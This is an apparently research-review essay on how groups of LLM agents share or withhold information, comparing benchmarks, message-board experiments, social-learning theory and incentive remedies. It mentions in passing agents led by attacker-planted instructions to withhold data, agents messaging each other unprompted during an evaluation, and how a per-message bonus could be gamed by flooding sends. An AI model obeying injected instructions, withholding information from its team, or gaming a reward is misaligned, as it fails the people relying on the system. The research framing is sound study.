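In HiddenBench, each agent gets its facts as a short list. In real work, the facts are more often somewhere in a long document. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on decisions based on contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each decision, the researchers identified a minimal set of facts, which together settle the answer but don't if any one is missing.

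The experiment compared one model that received all the facts, a team whose members each received one fact, and a team whose members each received documents containing their fact. For a question about payroll tax, for example, a member of the first team might be told that an employer paid George $5,012, while a member of the second might receive an excerpt in which that payment appears. Splitting the facts among a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points. Requiring members to find their facts in documents lowered it by another 19.9 points.

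An agent that has overlooked a fact in its own documents can't share it, however willing it is. Some agents also held back relevant facts because nobody had asked for them. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent chose which agent would speak and asked it a specific question. On finance problems, this worked less well than letting everyone speak in turn, particularly when one member held nearly all the facts. The questions were too narrow, and that member answered only what it was asked. Replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra disadvantage of having the facts in one place.

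More sharing can also do harm. In a set of tax problems, some agents had documents that contained no relevant facts. When Park and colleagues removed those agents' messages and left the others' unchanged, the success rate rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. They could not tell whether the extra messages did harm because they were misleading or because they were long.

Training improved some of these habits. Park and colleagues trained a small model on contract questions, rewarding it only for the quality of the final answer. After training, the coordinator questioned every member in all of the problems, up from 80.6%. It also did so on a new set of legal problems, but the average score there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. Evidently, the agents had not learned to make good use of the replies.

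### How common is "information withholding"?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, provides a widely used list of 14 ways in which groups of language-model agents fail. One is "information withholding", which doesn't have to be deliberate. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines it as a case where an agent "fails to share relevant information". *LumiMAS* (2025) applies it to agents that fail to pass on data because an attacker has planted instructions in what they read.

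*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a list of failures drawn from about 1,600 recorded runs of seven systems. Information withholding was the rarest, at 0.85% of the failures. Failure to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8%, and actions that didn't match the agent's own reasoning accounted for 13.2%.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) later found information withholding far more often. It used the same definitions to label conversations between small models, some of them on HiddenBench tasks. It labeled 18.5% of conversations as withholding before training and 18.7% after, although agents ignored their teammates less often after training.

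The two figures measure different things. The percentages for the 14 types in the original list add up to about 100, so 0.85% is a share of all recorded failures, while 18.5% is a share of conversations, each of which could have several labels. The tasks also differed. HiddenBench gives each agent information that no other agent has. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in Cemri and colleagues' study shared a workspace and a coordinating program. They therefore probably had less private information to withhold. Neither figure measures how often an agent chose to withhold information.

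### Telling a lack of skill from unwillingness

Information can go to waste even when agents are willing to share it, for four reasons. The agent that has a fact may not know that another agent needs it, may know but fail to mention it, or may state it unclearly, and the recipient may not use it. A tester has to rule these out before calling an agent unwilling, which requires changing something in the test and observing the effect.

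| What went wrong | What to do | If the agent lacked skill | If the agent was unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder didn't know of the need | Send it a clear, direct request | It sends the fact | It still doesn't |
| The holder knew but didn't say it | Remind it just before it acts | It sends the fact, whoever needs it | It still doesn't, or it helps only some agents |
| The holder said it unclearly | Make its own score depend on being understood | The message stays unclear | The message becomes clear |
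| The recipient didn't use it | Check when and how the fact arrived | It arrived on time and intact | It arrived late, altered or not at all |

None of these observations is conclusive by itself. For example, a higher score might make a careless agent try harder, and a fact can arrive late because the recipient didn't check its messages.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show how much it can matter whether an agent with information knows what its partner needs. In one task, one agent has an error code and the other has a manual with a yes-or-no instruction for each of up to 64 codes. If the agent with the manual doesn't know the code, it has to send all 64 answers, which takes 64 bits. If its partner sends the code first, the code takes six bits and the answer takes one. With messages limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), two Qwen models solved all 100 problems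 when the agent with the code spoke first, but only 74 when a script sent as much of the manual as would fit. The difference disappeared when the script wrote the manual in a more compact form.

Agents running another model, Gemma, left the error code out of their message in 32 of 50 exchanges, although it was the only thing their partners needed and the agents gained nothing by omitting it. In an experiment where agents had their own scores, the same omission could easily have been mistaken for a refusal to share. Yadav and colleagues' automated requests and HiddenBench's forced disclosure cannot distinguish such an omission from a refusal, and forced disclosure also removes the agent's choice.

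Agents can share accurate estimates and still not learn what they need to know. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived, and all combinations are equally likely. If each reports only its own estimate that the two match, both truthfully say 50%, and combining the estimates doesn't reveal whether they match. Naming the connectors would. When Chu and Shen tested 60 product checks of this kind, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44, and forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. An experimenter who asks agents for conclusions may therefore mistake a failure caused by the message format for reluctance to share.

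If the experimenter keeps a record of the messages, failure to use a fact is the easiest failure to distinguish from unwillingness to send it. Chu and Shen gave a Qwen model a complete manual of 1,024 entries, and it found the right one in 22 of 25 cases. When allowed to reason for longer, it found the right one in all 25. Often the problem is timing, since an agent may receive a fact long before it becomes relevant. Xue and colleagues had the program that runs the agents attach each finding to the code it concerned and show it to any agent that opened that code. Together with automatic checks on agreements between agents, this raised the share of tests that the teams passed by 28.2% on average compared with free-form messages.

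Experimenters can also question the agents directly. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask each agent after every action about the state of the task, its teammates' intentions and its own reasoning. They also record how often messages mention the key facts and how many agents change their vote. If an agent hears a decisive fact, repeats it correctly when questioned and then votes as before, it has probably failed to use the fact. But an agent's account of its reasoning may be wrong, and the questions may prompt it to think about its teammates more than it otherwise would.

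Agents are sometimes right to withhold information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) gives agents workplace tasks in which they should share some private facts and keep others, such as personnel matters, from certain colleagues. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1 for managing information. Agents tended to share either most of what they knew or nothing. In tasks like these, counting every unshared fact as a failure would penalise agents for discretion, so the experimenter has to establish what each agent was allowed to tell whom.

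## Sharing that nobody asked for

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents had an instruction to cooperate or a joint result to produce. In November 2026, Eichhorn and colleagues gave their agents neither. Each agent had its own score and a message board it could use or ignore. The study followed a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI started messaging one another unprompted.

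### Five agents and a message board

Each run used five copies of one model, working at the same time in private workspaces. Every agent had to learn eight hidden mathematical functions. A function turned six input numbers between −1 and 1 into one output, and only three of the inputs affected the output. The agent could choose inputs and see the exact output up to a fixed number of times per function, usually eight. It then wrote code to predict the output for new inputs.

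The researchers tested the code on 4,096 new inputs per function and scored it as

score = 1 / (1 + average squared error).

A perfect predictor scores 1, and a predictor that always answers zero scores about 0.5. The prompt defined each agent's objective as its own average score over its eight functions.

In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions, so together they could make 40 observations of each function. Nobody told them this. The prompt described two commands for a shared message board, one for reading and one for posting, but didn't mention other agents or suggest communicating. Control runs had no board.

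An agent gave up almost nothing by posting. In the formula c = s + a + d, s was very small because a post used one of the agent's 160 turns and none of its observations. The other two terms were zero because agents couldn't see anyone's final score during the run, and one agent's use of a function didn't leave less of it for the others.

### Who posted and who benefited

The table gives averages over ten runs per model, with eight observations per function. The last column compares scores with and without the board.

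| Model | Score without board | Messages per run | Change with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.314 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
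| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | +0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.021 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.019 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.014 |

Nine of the 13 models posted at least occasionally, while three Claude models and GPT-6 Luna never did. Only Astra, Sol and Argon gained much from having the board. The scores of the four models that never posted changed by between −0.021 and +0.014 even though their agents had no messages to read, so changes of about that size in the other models may also be due to chance.

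Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, higher than any other model's. On a single function, those scores would correspond to average squared errors of 0.59 and 0.06. Argon posted fewer messages than Astra, but its score rose three times as much, so the number of messages can't explain the difference.

### Reporting late and planning early

Claude Fable 5.1 agents posted almost exactly one message each. In most runs, they checked an empty board, solved their functions alone and posted a summary at the end, too late for other agents to use. Only about 4% of Fable agents read a message from another agent.

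Astra and Sol agents mostly followed their own plans at first and then pooled their observations. In one Astra run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe, the four communicating agents did not share results until they had used seven of their eight observations per function. The exchange gave them more data to fit, but they had only one observation per function left to follow up on what they had learned.

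Argon agents planned while they still had observations left. One wrote "please HOLD your queries", and the others waited for its first results, then tested different points. Another agent suggested which inputs affected each other, two more built models of those effects, and a fourth combined their work with the pooled data.

Planning early matters because agents that think alike tend to collect the same data. Suppose an agent tests the centre point and then changes each of the six inputs once, which takes seven observations. If five agents all do this, they make 35 observations, but only seven are different. If they divide the points first, all 35 can be different.

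The researchers had GPT-6 Astra split all 1,243 messages into units and label each unit's function. In Fable's messages, 92% of units stated information, and none asked for information or answered a request. Instructions to others made up 18% of Argon's units, compared with 8–9% for Astra and Sol. No person checked the labels, and the researchers chose which individual runs to describe as examples. Early planning could plausibly explain Argon's lead, but nobody has tested this, for instance by blocking access to the board until agents have made most of their observations.

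### When learning from others pays

Eichhorn and colleagues took their predictions from research on social learning, which is learning from others instead of by trial and error. The theory predicts that individuals will rely on others more when learning alone takes a lot of time or energy and when the others face a similar problem. *Social information use increases with decreasing winter temperature in a passerine bird* gives the usual reasoning for the first prediction. When food is scarce, an animal searching alone spends more time and energy finding any, so it has more to gain from watching others.

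Copying has a well-known limit, though. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes simulations by Rogers showing that a population full of successful copiers can do no better than one in which everyone learns alone.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a correct fact is worth 10 points and an outdated one nothing. Learning alone always gives the correct fact but costs 4, so it pays 6. Copying is free, but copiers take their fact from a random member of the previous generation, and there is a 10% chance that the world has changed since then. If a share s of the population copies, the chance p that a copied fact is correct settles, on average, at

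p = 0.9 × [(1 − s) + s × p].

The term in brackets is the chance that the copied individual had the right fact, either from learning alone or from a lucky copy.

| Share who copy | Average payoff from copying | Payoff from learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 6 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 6 |
| 83% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 6 |

Copying spreads as long as it yields more than 6. It stops spreading when five in six copy, and everybody then gets 6, the same as if copying were impossible.

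According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, copying raises the average payoff only if it reduces the payoff lost to individual learning or makes that learning more accurate. One strategy that does so is "critical social learning", in which individuals copy first and learn for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. In the example, if everyone can recognise an outdated fact and uses this strategy, nine in ten get the right fact by copying and lose nothing, while one in ten loses 4 by learning individually, so the average payoff is 9.6.

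Economists describe the same problem as free-riding on other people's exploration. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports mixed evidence on whether people explore less in groups. The message board mostly avoided the problem. Agents had a fixed number of observations that they could not save or transfer, so reading other agents' data gave them no reason to collect less of their own.

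### Fewer observations and shared functions

Eichhorn and colleagues tested the two predictions by giving five of the models 4, 8, 16 or 32 observations per function and varying whether the agents had none, four or all of their eight functions in common. Luna again posted nothing.

The other four posted more, on average, when they shared functions. The effect was statistically clear for Astra, and for Sol it depended on the number of observations. Agents could discover that they shared functions only by comparing values, so the difference should appear after they had read another agent's message. For Sol, it did. With 16 observations per function, Sol agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before first reading another agent's message, whether or not they shared functions. Afterwards they posted 7.7 if they shared none and 31.8 if they shared all. One Sol agent compared another's values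 with its own, reported that they didn't match, and never posted again.

The prediction about scarcity was less accurate. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer observations, as the theory suggests. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 observations and less with 4, when they needed help most. All four posted less with 32, and one Sol agent reasoned that 32 were probably enough.

The design is part of the problem, as the researchers acknowledge. Every agent in a group had the same number of observations, so when an agent needed more from the others, they also had less to give. Five agents with four observations each still have 20 per function between them, but Sol and Astra agents in such groups tended to ask for general advice and rarely for particular data. Giving one agent four observations and the others 32 would increase that agent's need without reducing what the others could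 share.

### Copying that narrows the search

On the message board, agents had to decide whether to share their information. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) made sharing automatic and studied whether agents used the information well. Each agent pursued its own reward and had a single allowance of tokens for searching, copying and acting.

In the first experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with different average payoffs, and could look at what another agent had just chosen and earned. A simple algorithm with no language model earned more when it could look, but the three language models tested earned 30–52% less reward per token. The drop was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS-20B.

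When GPT-OSS agents copied an option, it was better than the best one they had found alone in 93% of comparable cases. But once the agents saw good options, they stopped trying others, much as Rogers' model would suggest. Agents running a Qwen model often used up their tokens thinking before they made a choice. Even with each problem fixed separately, the groups that could copy did not reliably do better than the ones that couldn't.

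In the second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised "skill files", instructions that an agent reads before doing a task, and could copy each other's files. With copying, GLM-5.3-Flash agents improved sooner but ended at about the same accuracy, and GPT-OSS-120B agents used a third fewer tokens. At equal cost, agents that could copy did not clearly beat agents that learned alone, whichever model they used. When GPT-OSS agents could copy, a group's five final skill files typically descended from a single early revision, compared with almost five early revisions when they couldn't.

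GLM agents did better when their four chances to copy were spread over the whole run than when all four came in the first ten rounds. Early on, the other agents had little worth copying. This is consistent with Argon's success with early messages, because its agents were exchanging plans at that stage and didn't need finished results.

Language models may also copy less selectively than people do. In a group search task reported in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people, but how often an agent copied was only weakly related to how well it did. People, by contrast, seem to copy less than would benefit them most, a finding that *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports from several laboratories.

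### Why post at all?

Social learning theory mostly explains why an individual would use information from others, rather than why it would share its own. An animal can inform others just by feeding, but an agent on a message board has to write a post, and the data it shares can improve only the other agents' scores.

Some posts do benefit the poster. An agent that asks for data may receive it, and an Argon agent that tells the others which points to test can use the results. Sharing can also start an exchange, since others who recognise the same function may reply with their own observations. Sol posted more after it had found shared functions, which is consistent with this, but also with an agent that likes to be useful and has learned that its data are relevant.

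Fable's closing summaries need another explanation, because an agent that is about to stop can't benefit from a reply. Fable may be willing to help when it loses nothing by helping, or it may have a habit of reporting finished work, which its training as an assistant could have encouraged. It may also have taken the mention of a board as a hint to post there. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* suggests another possible motive, because individuals in its model gain from being listened to as well as from being well informed. No experiment shows that language-model agents are motivated by being listened to.

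A board that some agents could post to but never read would help to separate these explanations. Those agents would get nothing back, so any posts they still made would have to come from habit, a wish to help or their interpretation of the prompt.

Some agents also seem to respond to being asked. In a test without messaging tools, the agents had a shared folder that their instructions didn't mention. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight observations when the folder contained a fictitious agent's request for data, but no agent wrote anything when it was empty. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the request and none wrote a message, and some Fable agents dismissed it as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. Willingness to help can also depend on how busy an agent is. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, agents stopped doing favours when turns were scarce, but did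 them again when instructed to.

### Training agents to share, or not to

It is hard to reconstruct why a finished commercial model behaves as it does. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained small models themselves, so they could vary what sharing was rewarded for.

In one task, each of four agents received a private number from 1 to 99, and an agent succeeded by submitting all four numbers in order. Agents could send and read messages at any time. Groups trained with a reward for every agent when any of them succeeded solved 93% of new problems, compared with 13% for groups in which each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. A model trained to imitate its own successful groups solved 35%.

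Agents with the shared reward learned to send their number once, before reading anything. Agents with individual rewards learned to read first, and many eventually stopped sending. Jha and colleagues compare this with a public goods game.

It is a very mild public goods game, however. Telling the others a number takes nothing from the sender except the tokens in the message. The reward included a small deduction for tokens used, so c was slightly above zero and agents earned slightly more by staying silent. Without the deduction, individual rewards would have favored neither sending nor silence. Running that version would show whether sending disappears merely because nothing rewards it. The difference may not matter much to a designer, since real messages always use tokens.

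In a second task, four agents searched separate copies of the same maze, and any of them could find the exit alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones. Jha and colleagues explain that reports from others help each agent earn its own reward. This gives agents a reason to read reports but not to send them. They may have kept sending them because, unlike the agents in the number task, they had begun by imitating examples that included messages. An agent may also gain by reporting a dead end if the others then explore different passages and report what they find.

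Larger groups need more reliable sharing. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent, that agent has all the numbers 86% of the time in a group of four but only 46% of the time in a group of 16. Agents trained in groups of four kept a clear advantage in groups of up to 12, but all the methods struggled with 16. The researchers trained each version only once, on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat.

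### Notes that happen to help someone else

Agents can also share information unintentionally. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared place to store intermediate results. The prompts described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation that neither could finish alone.

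GPT-6 Astra agents used one another's results in 50 of 50 runs when the prompt included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", and in 1 of 50 without those words. A second team member rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got the same figures. All the agents looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and the instruction made them look again after their partner had written something.

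The agents were apparently keeping notes for themselves rather than sharing deliberately. When the researchers secretly gave each agent a private store, the pairs never solved the joint calculation, but Astra agents wrote down their intermediate results just as often, in 50 of 50 runs. Of the 381 agents that read another's entry while working on half a calculation, only 21 referred to anyone else in their recorded reasoning.

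Models differed mainly in whether they wrote notes. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents working on half a calculation wrote none in 100 runs of the original experiment, so their partners had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing value in the store beforehand, the same model solved the problem in 50 of 50 runs. The failures alone might have suggested that it was unwilling or unable to coordinate.

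The posts on Eichhorn and colleagues' board are different, because the agents asked each other questions and answered them. Fable's unread summaries may be closer to notes.

### Do more capable models share more?

Eichhorn and colleagues report that models that scored higher on their own tended to post more. Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship in the zero-cost experiment between a model's capability and the number of tasks its group completed.

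The two results conflict less than they seem to. The published averages for the 13 models give a correlation of about 0.76 between score alone and messages posted, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The correlation is still about 0.7 without the three models that posted the most. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, too few to rule out a correlation that strong.

The two experiments also differ in that one measured completed tasks and the other measured posts, which may achieve nothing. The improvement that the board produced is more comparable to completed tasks, but its correlation with the models' scores when working alone is only about 0.45, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. On this evidence, capability is a better predictor of how much agents post than of how much good the posts do.

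If the experiments really do differ, there may be several causes. All 13 models on the message board date from 2026, and newer models may have had more training in working with other agents. But being recent was not enough to make a model post. Claude Opus 5.5 posted nothing, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored almost the same as it did when working alone, posted seven or eight messages a run. Eichhorn and colleagues also ran every model at a low reasoning setting, and the silent ones might behave differently at a higher one.

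The agents' goals differed too. Yadav and colleagues' agents had a shared goal and a directory of who held what. On the message board, an agent had to work out that others might exist, that they might have the same functions, and that their data could raise its own score. A more capable model is more likely to realise this, and has a selfish reason to act on it. This explanation fits the results best, but a finding from HiddenBench counts against it. Agents there also had to realise that others knew something they didn't, and Li and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably do better in groups. Those models were mostly older, so both explanations may be partly right.

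Volunteering information and answering a request may be separate habits. Claude Sonnet 4 answered most requests in the zero-cost experiment, while its successor Sonnet 5.5 never posted on the board. When every agent stays silent, none receives a request, so the board can't show whether Sonnet 5.5 would have answered one. The shared-memory experiment also gives little reason to expect capable models to volunteer more. GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down their intermediate results in every valid run, but the larger Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50.

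Running the 13 newer models on Yadav and colleagues' task would show how much the results depend on the models' age. Changing one sentence of the message-board prompt so that agents aim for the group's average score would show how much the results depend on the goal. Testing mixed groups would also help, since a model that is silent among copies of itself might reply to a different model that asks.

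## Which remedies for social dilemmas carry over to free help

Most remedies for social dilemmas work by making it in a player's interest to help. A selfish player who gives up c by helping will still help if a payment, a better reputation or an avoided fine is worth more than c. When help is free, the smallest payment or fine should in theory be enough. But agents that withhold free help may be indifferent, may want to beat the others or bargain with them, or may be willing to help but disorganised. A larger reward may do little to change the behaviour of willing but disorganised agents.

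### Reputation over ten generations

Reputation gives an agent a reason to help a stranger, because others will hear of it and may help the agent later. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether groups of language-model agents would develop this kind of cooperation by themselves.

Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of a donation game. The donor decided how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so they couldn't return favours directly. The donor saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After each game the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

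Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups generally became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o groups became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups showed no reliable trend. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by giving 40% of its units, and a tenth-generation one planned to give 62%. For GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%. Claude groups failed to build cooperation in two of five runs. The first generations in those runs gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome.

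Reputation may not fully explain the rise in Claude's generosity. Vallinder and Hughes raise the possibility that new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they read, regardless of which agents had survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) added a neutral comparison to rule this out in its own experiment. But Claude's generosity rose less when donors could see only one round back, which suggests that the records mattered.

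### Gossip and the choice of partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system, in which twenty GPT-4o mini agents wrote verdicts on each other, gave scores from −1 to 1, gossiped, and decided whom to deal with again. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices at the end of the runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment |
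|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputation without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without reputation | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own records. But the researchers had made some agents prosocial from the start, so the system may have worked partly by helping willing agents find each other.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used only self-interested agents. After each donation decision, the recipient posted a public comment on the donor. None of the four reasoning models tested ever cooperated without these comments, but cooperation rates ranged from 69% to 100% with them.

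Zhu and colleagues also proved when such a system can sustain cooperation. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, so a donor pays c now and can expect b a turn later. If it values the next turn at γ times the present one, helping is worthwhile when

γb ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition requires γ to be at least one third. With c = 0, the condition always holds, so we can no longer use it to identify where reputation can work. Cooperation isn't guaranteed in either game, because everyone refusing to help is still an equilibrium.

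In practice reputation has been unreliable. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in *CoopEval* and told each agent to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% the payoff from full cooperation, the agents reached 7% with no remedy and 23% to 32% with reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. The mixture of models may partly explain why these results differ from those of Zhu and colleagues, whose groups each ran a single model. Tewolde and colleagues also told agents to expect fewer future rounds, although the agents didn't respond to that as theory predicts.

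### Reputation when help is free

None of these experiments made help free, but the donation game shows what would change if it were. If agents refuse to help anyone known to have refused others, a selfish agent gains nothing by withholding a free fact and risks losing 3 points later. Reputation therefore gives an otherwise indifferent agent a reason to share, even if others rarely learn of a refusal.

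However, carrying out the threat to refuse help is more wasteful when help is free. If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3, refusing a bad partner loses the group 2 points. If help is free, the donor saves nothing by refusing, so the group loses all 3.

Avoiding a bad partner is also difficult if nobody else has what it knows. In Yadav and colleagues' zero-cost experiment, each piece of information had one holder at the start. If an agent held ten of the 100 pieces and never sent any, the chance that another agent's new task needed none of them would be

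(90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 0.65.

So 35% of new tasks would stall. They would pile up because the program replaced a task only after an agent had submitted it. On average, each of the other nine agents would finish fewer than four tasks before stalled tasks filled both its places, compared with about 20 in a cooperative group. Cutting ties with the silent agent would not free those places.

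The agents in that experiment could already judge each other informally and post warnings on the public channel. In the example printed in the paper, agent 4's notes describe agent 7 as trustworthy and agent 5 as unresponsive. A formal score might still help, but only if it distinguished an agent that refused a request from one that hadn't noticed it.

### Punishment

Vallinder and Hughes ran a second version in which donors could spend x units to take 2x from the recipient. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, and their groups ended up much poorer. Claude groups ended up somewhat richer on average, but punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful of cases across all five runs. If the option helped them, it must have done so mainly as a threat, but the runs varied so much that chance could also explain the difference.

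Other experiments give little reason to expect agents to punish well. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, agents contributed slightly less to the shared pot when they had the option to punish, and some models punished the higher contributors. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents discuss and write rules for their own groups. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish each other, although they did propose penalties for the system to administer.

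When help is free, an agent saves nothing by withholding it, so any fine it expects to pay would outweigh the savings. But if other agents have to pay to impose the fine, punishment adds a cost to a situation that had none. Fines also fall on agents that overlooked a request, and losing money doesn't help an agent keep track of its messages.

### Three remedies tested on free help

Yadav and colleagues tested three remedies in the zero-cost experiment: paying agents for sharing, giving them a three-step procedure, and hiding the other agents' results. The table gives the average number of tasks completed per run. For comparison, the script that always asks, shares and submits completed 204.

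| Model | Original version | Bonus | Procedure | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 162.8 | 164.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 125.8 | 139.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 123.0 | 128.8 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 137.3 | 166.4 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 137.3 | 156.8 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 68.2 | 75.0 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 62.8 | 42.0 |
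| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 25.2 |

The paper's main comparison gives percentage changes, which exaggerate gains from a low starting point. Hiding results raised GPT-4.1-mini's output by 114%, but that was 13 more tasks, and the model still completed only 12% as many tasks as the script did. o3-mini's 29% gain was 30 more tasks.

All three changes raised o3-mini's output to between 123 and 133 tasks. It would be surprising if such different remedies fixed the same fault almost equally well. The original average had a margin of error of 17 tasks, so part of the apparent gain may come from an original average that was low by chance.

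### Paying for each piece sent

The bonus was $1,000 for each piece that an agent truthfully sent, in addition to the $10,000 that the recipient earned for a completed task. At the start, a task needs 3.6 pieces from other agents on average, so the bonuses for one task could come to more than a third of its value.

The o3 agents responded most to the bonus, going from 34.4 tasks to 100.0, which is still just under half of the script's output. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the bonus led models that had been withholding information to cooperate.

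Over half of the proportional gain in completed tasks came from better submission, which the bonus didn't reward. The share of ready tasks that o3 agents submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%, while the share of requests they answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%. More information was still reaching the agents that needed it. Dividing completed tasks by the submission rate suggests that agents had all four pieces for about 77 tasks per run before the bonus and 129 with it. Agents may have been slow to submit when they suspected that others had sent them false values, and the bonus could have eased that suspicion by rewarding only true ones.

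A response to payment also doesn't prove that an agent is selfish. If the agents counted bonuses as system revenue, even an agent devoted to the group had a new reason to send. An agent that wrongly believed it would lose any piece it sent might have accepted $1,000 as compensation. Announcing a bonus also reminds agents that sharing matters.

Varying the size of the bonus would help separate these explanations. A bonus of $1 should be enough for an agent that is indifferent or needs a reminder, but an agent that wants to stay ahead of the recipient should need much more. Each piece is a quarter of what a task requires, so it is worth about $2,500 to the recipient, and a sender who gets $1,000 still gains less than the recipient. Real models may not follow this pattern exactly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns that a rule designed for a perfectly rational player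 may not influence a language model whose behaviour depends on its prompt.

A payment for sending can also encourage agents to send things nobody needs. Yadav and colleagues cancelled duplicate transfers, so an agent couldn't be paid twice for sending the same piece to the same recipient, but it could still be paid for a first copy that nobody had requested. An agent with ten pieces could have sent all of them to each of the other nine agents in the first round and earned $90,000, as much as it would earn from nine tasks.

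Such a flood of messages would have been useful in this experiment, because the group could complete up to 380 tasks if everyone sent everything at once. No model came close to that total, so the agents weren't pursuing the bonus very hard. In other settings extra messages can do serious harm, as Park and colleagues found with tax problems. A designer could reduce that risk by rewarding the sender only when the recipient uses the information to complete a task.

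### Spelling out the procedure

When cooperation requires a sacrifice, instructions can show agents how to cooperate but don't remove the temptation to defect. The warning that helped Piatti and colleagues' fishing agents worked partly because it included the amount they could sustainably catch. When help is free, instructions have to overcome less temptation to withhold it.

Yadav and colleagues added three steps to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they need from the agents that have it, send what others have requested, and submit a task as soon as they have the information. GPT-5-mini's output rose from 78.7 tasks to 156.8, and its agents used 3.3 messages per task instead of 10.6. DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 93.5 tasks to 166.4, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's with the same steps.

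Both starting figures are uncertain, so these gains may be overstated. The runs that supplied GPT-5-mini's private notes averaged 113.6 tasks. If those runs followed the original rules, using their average as the starting figure would reduce the procedure's benefit from 99% to 38%. DeepSeek-R1's starting figure was probably unusually low, but with the procedure the model reached 82% of the script's output, which is higher than its results in shorter and longer games.

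Yadav and colleagues treat the procedure as a remedy for lack of skill and count GPT-5-mini among the models it helped in this way, but earlier in the paper they classify GPT-5-mini as limited by unwillingness to cooperate. Testing the whole procedure can't settle which is right, because the second step, sending, directly tells agents to share. Testing each step separately could settle it. If the sending step alone produced most of the gain, agents had been failing to answer requests, perhaps because they hadn't realised that the group's goal required it. If the other two steps produced most of the gain, the problem was in asking or submitting.

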